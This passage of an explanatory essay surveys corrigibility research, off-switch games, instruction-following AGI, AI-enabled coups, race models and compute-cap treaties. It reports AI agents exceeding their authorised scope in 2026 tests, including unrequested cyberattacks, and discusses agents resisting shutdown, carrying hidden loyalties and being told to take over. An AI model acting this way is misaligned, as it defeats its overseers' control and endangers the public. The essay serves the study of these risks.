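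Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more optimistic model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the human allows the action is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e here is the mathematical constant and β measures how unreliable she is. When β is 5, she wrongly blocks an action worth 10 about 12 percent of the time, and one worth 1 about 45 percent of the time. The model is reasonable for someone who is paying attention, but the driver in the Uber crash failed to react when a life was at stake.

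They don't think an agent should always defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also found that designers can't simply maximize an agent's uncertainty. In their simulations, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait, but past a certain point it also made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

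A more serious objection is that the robot might be uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent that is told to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about which drug to use, but the programmers' mistake was in how they defined the goal. The game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot's goal is the human's payoff and that her choice reveals it. It also makes the switch the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself.

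### Good enough to improve

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted that corrigibility had to depend on such finely balanced incentives. In a 2017 post also called *Corrigibility*, he described an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. It turns off when she presses the button because she wants it to at that moment. It doesn't need a full theory of her values to predict this, or to predict that she would object to being misled. Christiano expected more capable systems to predict such things better.

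He also argued that errors in an agent's corrigibility would tend to shrink over time. A roughly corrigible agent knows that its overseer would like it to understand her better, so it should help her improve it, and any successors it designs should be more corrigible still. Christiano called this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that developers would only have to get close enough to corrigibility for this process to begin. An agent that has learned a slightly distorted version of human values, by contrast, will try to preserve the distortion. He worried that Russell's approach lacked this safety margin, because an agent that inferred the human's values slightly wrongly could end up working against her.

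This would make the problem much easier, but it depends on what "close enough" means. Developers can reward a system for behaving as if it were corrigible, but they can't yet reliably measure why it does so. A system that accepts correction only because resistance would fail looks the same in training as one that would accept correction even if it could resist. Christiano conceded that learned corrigibility wouldn't protect against failures of the learning itself, for example in situations unlike those in training.

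### The good employee

AI companies already train their models to follow instructions, and Seth Herd thinks they will mostly rely on this when they build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), he compares an AGI that follows instructions to a good employee. If the boss asks for more sales of one product, the employee doesn't ruin sales of another to get them. An employee who thinks the boss needs a holiday asks before cancelling her meetings. Herd calls this "do what I mean and check".

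An obedient AI agent is attractive because nobody has to work out the right values for the distant future before switching it on. Its principal can ask how it would interpret a command, tell it to be honest about its faults, and have it redesigned if she doesn't like the answers. Herd expects this to work only if AI improves slowly enough for people to keep asking these questions.

A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd was less confident. An agent that cares about completing its last instruction has a reason to resist a new one, which is the coffee problem again. He suggested making readiness for the next instruction its main priority, but that would give it a reason to resist shutdown, since an agent that is off can't receive instructions. He ended up ranking shutdown on command first, openness to new instructions second, and the current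 task last. He admitted that this felt like a clumsy hack, though he noted that current models can rank several goals fairly well.

He also pointed out that companies train models to pursue several goals at once, including solving hard problems and refusing harmful requests. An agent with a long memory could reason about how these goals fit together and act on its conclusions, and nobody can predict which goal it would prioritize.

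Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, proposes in *0. CAST* (2024) to avoid the mixture by training a system to have corrigibility as its only goal. Honesty, caution and obedience would matter to it only because they help people control and correct it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies this proposal to the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots. Their overriding aim would be to empower designated human principals to guide and correct them.

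An instruction-follower and Harms's agent would often behave the same way. They might differ if the technician had forgotten to ask for the activity logs she needed to notice a problem. The instruction-follower could leave the logs out without disobeying her. Harms's agent should supply them so that she can notice the problem and correct it.

Like Christiano, Harms relied on nearly corrigible systems helping people make them more corrigible. He was never very optimistic, since he thought disaster was likely even if developers took every precaution, and he would have preferred to halt the research. He has since become more doubtful. He reports that his attempt to define corrigibility mathematically "failed catastrophically", and in November 2025 he published a critique of his own work that also questioned the basin of attraction. According to the summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with him,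 no AI company is working on Harms's plan.

### How well current agents keep within bounds

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argues for a limit on what agents can do, whatever their disposition. It reviews agent products and research and sorts the systems by how much control the user gives up. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which path the program takes, then which software tools to use, then whether to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits people have set. The paper finds that risks to safety, security and privacy increase with each level, partly because steps that are harmless on their own can combine into something harmful.

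"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" favors semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and discovered the error.

The review doesn't measure how fast the risks rise. Its claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit seems to conflict with its finding that help and efficiency can increase with autonomy. The threshold for full autonomy is also unclear. Programming agents such as Claude Code routinely write and run code, so whether they count as fully autonomous depends on how reliably their limits constrain them.

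In several cases in 2026, the limits did not hold. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the agent completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse were off, so these figures don't show how often customers would see such behaviour. Even at 6.3 percent, ten independent runs of the same kind would have about a 48 percent chance of including at least one such attack.

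The evaluation organisation METR found in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a July cybersecurity evaluation had joined an attack on Hugging Face's real systems. In September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

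These cases are evidence against the assumption that companies can already train agents to respect their instructions. Herd's intuition was that even one failure to obey in a thousand would be far too many. The cases are weaker evidence about whether agents can be stopped, because an agent might exceed its assignment and still stop when told to. The comparison of Astra with Sol is a warning sign, but two models in one simulation are not enough to establish that more capable agents obey less.

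### Whose payoff is U?

Suppose developers could build an agent that kept to its instructions and never resisted shutdown. In the off-switch game, U is the payoff to the human with the switch. For a hospital technician, U is high when the pumps work, but for an extortionist, it could be the ransom a hospital pays to get its pumps back. By the same inequality, the agent would still be right to wait for the extortionist's approval, and it would go ahead with an action that horrified everyone else if he approved it.

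Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that the human in their game could represent all of humanity. In theory, nobody could then use the agent against humanity as a whole, but some particular person or committee still has to control the off switch. Harms acknowledges that corrigible AI is extremely vulnerable to misuse and says a very powerful system should answer only to wise representatives.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the worst case. People who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could do this work would remove that obstacle. A head of state might replace staff with systems that openly obey him alone. Someone inside an AI company might give its models a hidden loyalty, which the models could pass on to the successors they help build. A small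 group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover that nobody else could match.

Nobody has carried out such a coup, so this argument rests on history and on what AI might become able to do. It should still worry anyone who wants obedient agents, because a would-be dictator needs perfect obedience, and an agent with bad values of its own might disobey him.

### Does obedience do more harm than good?

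The philosopher Inchul Yum concluded in 2024 that progress in aligning AI is likely to make the world less safe overall, because systems that people can control are also easier to misuse. Yum weighed good results of aligned AI, such as better cancer detection, against bad ones, such as more surveillance, and judged that the bad outweighed the good. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini replies that many of these results would happen anyway as AI improves, so Yum should have considered how much alignment work changes the chance of each one, compared with a world in which AI advances without it.

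Yum's list also left out the main benefit, a lower chance that people lose control of a powerful system. He regarded the failures of misaligned AI as mostly harmless, and gave examples such as a mistranslated name. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear a catastrophe are thinking of agents that competently do something unintended, not simple programs that make silly mistakes.

The disagreement is over whether alignment work lowers the chance of an AI takeover by more than it raises the chance of an equally bad misuse. For example, using made-up numbers, if the work cuts the chance of a takeover from 10 percent to 5 percent and raises the chance of misuse from 2 percent to 4 percent, it is worth doing. If it raises the chance of misuse to 9 percent instead, it does more harm than good.

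Kirk-Giannini is right about the comparison, but neither Yum nor the reply shows whether misuse would rise by enough, which depends largely on who ends up with obedient systems. Herd prefers obedient systems to ones built to act on human values, though he thinks nobody should be building AGI yet and worries about what happens as obedient systems spread to more people.

### Orders an agent should refuse

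A common answer is that an agent should obey most orders but refuse the worst ones. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to set rules against AI helping with coups, and to apply them to use within their own companies as well as to use by customers. Companies already train chatbots to refuse some harmful requests.

A commenter on Herd's 2025 post argues that this training produces little more than a reflex. More capable agents will be able to harm other people in far too many ways for anyone to list. To refuse the right orders, an agent would have to weigh the consequences for others, which requires a good grasp of human values. This brings back the problem that obedience was supposed to postpone. An agent that judges its principal's orders might also decide that she is wrong to switch it off.

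An agent could disobey an order to help with a coup and still let people shut it down, since neither requires it to act. That seems a sensible rule, and it would protect against a principal who can only give orders. It wouldn't stop one who can retrain the agent, because a fully corrigible agent would also let him remove its refusals.

Someone else would therefore have to control what he can change. Davidson and his co-authors recommend independent audits for hidden loyalties, and they want several parties to have access to the most capable systems so that no small group has sole access. In a discussion under Christiano's post, participants consider an AI that enforces a treaty between two parties. If either party could correct the AI, that party could break the treaty, so one participant suggests that the AI answer to a court. The same arrangement might work for an agent inside a government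 or a large company, if the court could check and correct it. But an extortionist running his own copy of a model could make himself its only principal.

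## The objection that others will leave the human out

The extortionist with his own copy of a model is the kind of actor that the non-adoption argument is about. The argument has four premises:

1. A design for human control restrains only the systems that people run with it.
2. Other people can get a comparable capability.
3. At least one of them will use it without the design.
4. One such use can cause harm that the people who kept the design can't prevent.

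If all four are true, the design can't make the world safe by itself. The first is true almost by definition, and the rest are empirical. Whether others can get the capability depends on how hard it is to train, steal or download a comparable model. Whether any of them will leave the design out depends on their motives and on what they would lose by using it. Whether adopters can prevent the harm depends on how well defenders with good AI systems can stop attackers with similar ones.

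The argument also requires a single actor who fits all three empirical premises. The extortionist may not be able to get a leading model, a large state has a lot to lose from a disaster, and a careless hospital chain will probably cause only harm that others can contain. This makes the argument harder to establish than the list suggests, although with enough possible actors, one may well fit all three premises.

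The objection applies to every approach to alignment, not only to human control. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* points out that anyone with an aligned AGI could probably build a misaligned agent by the same methods, so the danger is hardly a reason to reject one approach in particular. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), Drexler also assumes that someone will eventually build a self-improving general agent, and he thinks AI services could help keep the world safe from it.

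But some designs may be more tempting to abandon than others, and critics of tool AI think it is especially tempting.

### Why the users of a tool might want an agent

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will keep replacing tools with agents because agents are better at getting things done, and because their freedom to act also makes them better at learning.

The first reason rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the other parts take up a growing share of the time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions. If patching a pump takes an AI system 50 minutes and a technician then spends 10 minutes checking the work, skipping her check would save a sixth of the time. If a better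 system does its part in 5 minutes, the job takes 15 minutes, and skipping the check would save two-thirds. People therefore have more to gain by leaving the human out as the AI gets better.

AI companies seem to see a market for agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who predicted in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year.

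Gwern's second reason is that a program may need far fewer examples if it can choose them itself. Suppose it has to find the pressure at which a pump's alarm goes off, to within one part in a thousand. With randomly chosen pressures, it would need something like a thousand readings. If it can choose each pressure, it can halve the remaining range every time and finish in about ten readings, because 2^10 is 1,024. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, a Go program that first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

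He adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance at the task, so a hospital worried about a rare but disastrous action could still be better off with the tool.

Gwern concludes that relying on tools is a "highly unstable equilibrium", because people who use agents will outcompete those who don't. But he concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the switch to agents. So he has shown that there is pressure to drop the human, but its strength depends on how much of a disadvantage oversight actually is.

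The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the part about learning. He thinks tools and agents will specialise instead of competing, because it is hard to beat training on a fixed set of data for turning computing power into intelligence. He says 99.9 percent of the computation for GPT-3.5 went into a model that only predicts the next word, which a light "adapter" then turned into a chatbot. That figure describes one early model, and companies have since used much more training by trial and error.

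Barak doesn't deny that people will build agents, and he doesn't claim that humans must always stay in the loop. If anything, his view implies that leaving the human out is easier, because anyone who has a good predictor already has most of what they need to build an agent.

### Would a tool recommend becoming an agent?

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI might itself recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources she has. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the cleverest one. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter. A plan could also have the same result as a side effect, without saying so explicitly, or it could arrange things so that people consult the tool constantly and always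 do what it suggests.

A commenter replied that a tool told to do a limited task and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on, just as Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong's side answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still turn it into an agent. Another commenter expected future tools to grow out of earlier ones that hadn't turned themselves into agents, which would give developers some experience to go on. Armstrong's side granted that the argument is certain to work only in a toy example, and that how far it generalises is "the real question".

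Armstrong also says that the tool would be motivated to make people turn it into an agent, but this doesn't follow from the argument. Karnofsky's program would rank the plan first, and the user could pick the second plan. It does follow that she might not want to, because if the top plan is better, a user in a hurry has a reason to accept it. By accepting it, she becomes a non-adopter. One commenter asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time, and nobody in the discussion had much of an answer.

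### If everyone has an obedient AGI

Agents that follow orders avoid Gwern's problem, since their owners keep the advantages of agency. But in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd (2024) argues that they lead to a different version of the objection. Herd assumes that developers succeed at alignment, so the first AGIs do what their principals tell them. If AI improves fairly slowly, none of these AGIs is powerful enough to carry out a pivotal act without great risk or bloodshed, so more and more people get one. The AGIs will soon be able to improve themselves repeatedly, and eventually someone tells one to hide, improve itself and take over.

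Herd compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, played only once. Each player does better by attacking, no matter what the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody attacked. He thinks whoever attacks first would probably win.

The comparison fits a would-be dictator better than it fits most governments. A government that prefers peace to ruling what is left after a war would attack only if it expected someone else to attack first. It might hold back if it could trust the others.

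One commenter found a contradiction in Herd's argument. If the first attacker wins, the attack has stopped everyone else from building a rival AGI, which is what a pivotal act is supposed to do, so pivotal acts can't be too hard. If they are too hard, the first attacker can't keep new rivals from appearing, and attacking first doesn't win.

Another commenter answered that an act can succeed and still be very difficult. A better answer is that an attack may be hard only for people with scruples. A responsible company might refuse to start a war to stop its rivals, while an attacker who didn't care how many people died could use the same technology to win. This removes the contradiction, but the argument now depends on ruthless people getting an AGI before anyone has found a tolerable way to stop them. A cautious company also couldn't solve the problem with a deliberately weak system. *Pivotal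 outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nothing able to prevent every other AGI "is passively safe in virtue of its weakness." The same post opposes encouraging anyone to attempt such an act alone.

Other commenters doubted that attackers would have so large an advantage. One thought such an advantage plausible in biotechnology but not in every other field. Another pointed out that each principal would have superhuman advice, and that a well-designed system would warn its principal if an attack was likely to end in disaster for everyone. Such a warning might restrain a rational government, but not someone who wanted the disaster.

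Herd himself cited nuclear weapons, which nine countries have without having destroyed each other. A commenter suggested that more owners might mean more deterrence, because everyone else would unite against an attacker. This works only if people can tell who attacked, and in Herd's scenario the attacker hides first. The number of owners also matters if some of them can't be deterred. Suppose, hypothetically, that each owner has a 0.1 percent chance per year of ordering an attack. The chance of at least one attack would be 36 percent over 50 years with nine owners, and 59 percent in the first year with 900.

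After the discussion, Herd thought that people could survive with a handful of AGIs under a few governments, though not indefinitely. He hoped that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI would see the danger and agree to stop others from building more. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, he later predicted that the US government would recognise AGI's importance for national security and pursue it. He thought that if the government did so soon enough, it might work with China to slow the spread of AGI.

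### When everyone means well

Someone may leave the human out even if nobody is ruthless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone. If each acts on her own judgement, the person most optimistic about the step decides for the whole group. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize's value.

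In their model N agents consider a step whose true value is V*. Each agent's estimate is V* plus a random error, and she acts if the estimate is positive. F(d) is the probability that an error is no larger than d. The probability that at least one agent acts is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose ten developers are each deciding whether to release an agent without an approval step. The release would be harmful, with V* = −1, and their errors in judging its value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has about a 16 percent chance of mistakenly thinking the release is a good idea. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent with four developers and 82 percent with ten, even though those in the larger group are just as careful and well informed.

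The paper gives a real example from the 1970s. Four governments probably knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive* magazine worked it out and published it, because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

The model has two assumptions, that errors are independent and that agents act on their first impressions. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* disputes the second. A developer's choice matters only if no one else releases the agent. If the others all act on their impressions, their restraint means that they all think the release is harmful, and a developer who favours it should probably conclude that she is mistaken. But if everyone reasons this way and holds back, their restraint no longer reveals what they think, and she has only her own judgement to rely on. The solution is for each developer with a favourable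 impression to go ahead only some of the time.

In the post's example, 15 agents each form an impression that is right 75 percent of the time. Each agent with a favourable impression should act with a probability of about 15 percent. By the post's formulas, a harmful release then happens about 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if everyone acts on first impressions. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

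Careful reasoning helps, but discussion among the actors helps much more. Bostrom and colleagues also recommend voting, sharing information, and deferring to existing institutions. They cite the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to pause recombinant DNA research until a conference could discuss its safety. The pause held until that conference, at Asilomar in February 1975. However, these remedies work only on people who accept them. Their paper describes five nations voting on a climate project that one of them intends to carry out whatever the result.

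There is also a case for letting people act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history doesn't clearly support their advice against acting alone. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that mavericks may have done good in the past because everyone else was too deferential.

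Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, thinks society often copes well with overconfident individuals. A researcher who is too hopeful about a new malaria drug does little harm, because years of testing will catch the mistake. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. His view seems right for AI designs that leave out human control, because if a developer has misjudged the risk and the result is irreversible, there is no later testing to catch the mistake.

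### When the developers are rivals

Competition also gives developers a reason to cut safety even when they agree about the risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so more precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

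A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the lower safety costs it ε. The gain and the loss balance when

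s = μ/(en)

or at full safety, s = 1, if this formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams would choose 0.2.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risks. If every team knows every capability, the outcome depends on the best team's lead Δ over the second. The best team wins with safety Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. This is the highest safety level at which the second team doesn't gain by cutting its own safety to overtake.

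For μ = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

With five teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80 percent even when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities. More teams and more enmity both increase the danger in these cases. Knowledge also increases it, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. But when capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer if each knows only its own strength, since the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking chances. And if μ is 2, two teams that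 know nothing about their capabilities choose full safety even at maximum enmity, so rivalry doesn't always lead people to abandon a safe design.

The model makes two strong assumptions: the team with the highest score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax both in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They find that when luck plays a large enough part in who wins, cutting safety isn't worth the risk, and the race is perfectly safe. Revealing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. But when the losers' precautions also affect the risk, they find that the total danger rises, because each team bears less of the harm from its own carelessness.

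*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) attributes the danger to the whole race, not only to its winner. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Firms that are level with each other pause when they are slightly past that point but race when they are far past it, probably because each further step adds less risk than the one before, which leaves firms far past the point with less to gain by stopping.

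*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in this kind of model, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back together. This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 result, in which ignorance of capabilities was safest. The difference arises because firms that want to pause together need to see whether the other has paused, while the teams in the older model have no agreement to keep.

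There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers who were behind in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Their attitudes to risk didn't fully explain this. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rivalry between states, a state far less capable than the leader doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Being behind may tempt people to take risks mainly when they still have a chance of winning.

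### Ten developers

In the 2013 race model, a team that comes last can't hurt anyone, but the non-adoption argument depends on the assumption that it can. The case where any developer could cause a disaster is therefore worth working out.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. If a human-control design cuts a developer's risk to 0.5 percent and nine developers adopt it, the chance falls to 1 − 0.995^9 × 0.95, or about 9 percent. If only seven adopt it, the chance is about 17 percent.

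More than half of the remaining 9 percent comes from the one developer who didn't adopt the design, so the critics are right that adoption by most developers isn't sufficient. But their adoption still removed about three-quarters of the risk.

This depends heavily on the failures being independent. Developers read the same papers and train their models in similar ways, so one mistaken idea could affect all of them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that current methods have a serious hidden flaw. If the flaw exists, each developer without the design has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, and each adopter has a 5 percent chance. If it doesn't, nobody causes one. Each developer's average risk is the same as before. In the most extreme case, a single shared factor determines who fails, and whenever it is bad enough to make an adopter fail, every non-adopter fails too.

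| Developers who adopt the design | Independent failures | Possible shared flaw | One roll for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| Seven | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| Nine | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| All ten | 5% | 4% | 0.5% |

If ten developers may share a flaw, adoption by nine of them removes only about a third of the risk. If they would all fail together or not at all, adoption by nine removes none of it, because the tenth still fails whenever any of them would have. In that case, the risk falls only if all ten adopt the design.

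That weakens the case for partial adoption if a single disaster would be irreversible. For harms that people can recover from, such as attacks on hospitals, the number of disasters matters too. In all three columns, the average number is 0.5 if nobody adopts the design and 0.095 if nine developers do. So partial adoption can prevent many recoverable disasters even when it does little to prevent an irreversible one.

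The example also assumes that users stay with their current developer. If the design makes a system slower, some of them will move to the developer who left it out. Suppose the ten developers start with equal shares of the users and each developer's risk grows with its share, as it might if the main danger is misuse by customers. If a fifth of the adopters' users move to the one hold-out, the total risk rises from 9 percent to about 16 percent, nearly as high as if two more developers had refused the design. If half of them move, it rises to 26 percent, and if they all move, it returns to 40 percent.

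The users who leave first for a developer that doesn't require human approval may be the ones who most want to do something a human approver would stop, so their leaving could add more risk than their numbers suggest. But if the main danger is an accident during training, the number of users matters less, and the developer's extra customers add risk mainly because their revenue helps fund larger systems.

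Even without such movement, a risk that recurs every year accumulates. If the independent 5 percent is an annual risk, a disaster becomes more likely than not after a little over a year when nobody adopts the design, and after about seven years when nine developers do. The extra years could be very valuable, but only if someone uses them to keep the capability from spreading or to prepare defences against those who misuse it.

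## Denying others the capability or defending against it

People who accept the non-adoption argument can try to stop others from getting the capability or prepare the world to withstand what others do with it. Most want some of each but disagree about which to rely on, and the two can conflict. For example, releasing a strong model openly makes it available to every hospital's defenders but also makes it impossible to keep the model from attackers.

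### If the bomb had been easy

The most general argument for denial applies to other technologies as well as AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 how to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard couldn't have kept this secret for long, because any inventive science student would eventually have worked it out. Governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs, and a few of those would have destroyed cities. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

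His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and countries can't reliably solve global problems together. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or if global output falls by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

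Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be attackers might reduce the risk from a very destructive technology by only 5 or 10 percent. As a simplified illustration, suppose nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and every order of magnitude from one to a million is equally likely. If R people are willing to attack, the chance that they are enough is log₁₀(R)/6. Halving R lowers that chance by log₁₀(2)/6, or about 5 percentage points. If the uncertainty covers only three orders of magnitude, the reduction is about 10 points. Even persuading half of all would-be attackers to use a safe AI design would therefore do little against a threat of this kind.

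Bostrom concludes that a general solution would need much stronger policing within countries and much stronger governance between them. As an example of such policing, he describes everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with computers interpreting the recordings from its cameras and microphones. He says people already know the dangers of such a system well, and he doesn't weigh them. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

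Less drastic measures can work if the technology needs something rare. Bostrom thinks restricting materials is a good way to reduce some threats, but fails when the ingredients are widely available. Much of the dispute over denying people AI is about whether its ingredients are more like enriched uranium or more like glass and batteries.

### Two plans with numbers

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that developers shouldn't be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which choose their actions for the sake of goals far in the future. Such agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, and tests are unlikely to reveal it. Cohen and colleagues also want governments to require reports and strictly control the resources that go into these agents. Bengio and Russell are among the co-authors, so two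 of the people behind the designs described earlier apparently don't expect good designs to be enough.

To enforce this, a government has to recognise a dangerous agent before anyone builds it. Two later plans use the amount of computation as a proxy for danger. They measure it in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on a chip.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants to prevent AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to build powerful tools instead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft the full text of a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence altogether, possibly for decades.

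| | Aguirre's caps | The draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | At first, companies that operate in the United States or use chips made there; later, countries that sign an international agreement | Every country that joins, led by the United States and China; those that stay out lose access to AI chips |
| What it bans | Training with more than 10^27 operations, or running a system at more than 10^20 operations per second | Training with more than 10^24 operations, or further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 |
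| What needs oversight | Training above 10^25 operations, which developers must register | Training above 10^22 operations, which American and Chinese inspectors must approve on site |
| Which chips it covers | Linked clusters that can perform 10^18 operations per second | Clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips |
| How it is enforced | Chips that need regular permission to keep computing, backed by law | Inspections and sanctions, then sabotage or military force as a last resort |

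The treaty's ban begins at a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that lower limit, among them DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3×10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous, and because they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. They accept that nobody can recall models that are already released. The treaty would only stop people from improving those models with a lot of further training.

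Aguirre designed his cap to prevent runaway superintelligence, and he admits that it probably wouldn't prevent a general AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption. He relies on regulation and liability for that. Companies would have to pay for any harm done by a system that combined all three properties he considers dangerous, even if they had taken reasonable care. A system that could do very little without direct human involvement would face only the ordinary rules. This would give companies a financial reason to keep a human in control, but it wouldn't affect an extortionist whom nobody can find or sue.

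The treaty limits cluster size to make illegal training impractically slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full capacity, they would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Someone with fewer chips than the limit could still train a small model, but not one at the banned scale in any reasonable time.

### Why the plans count chips

Neither cap depends on whether a person approves what the finished system does, because an outsider can count chips but can't see whether someone gave approval.

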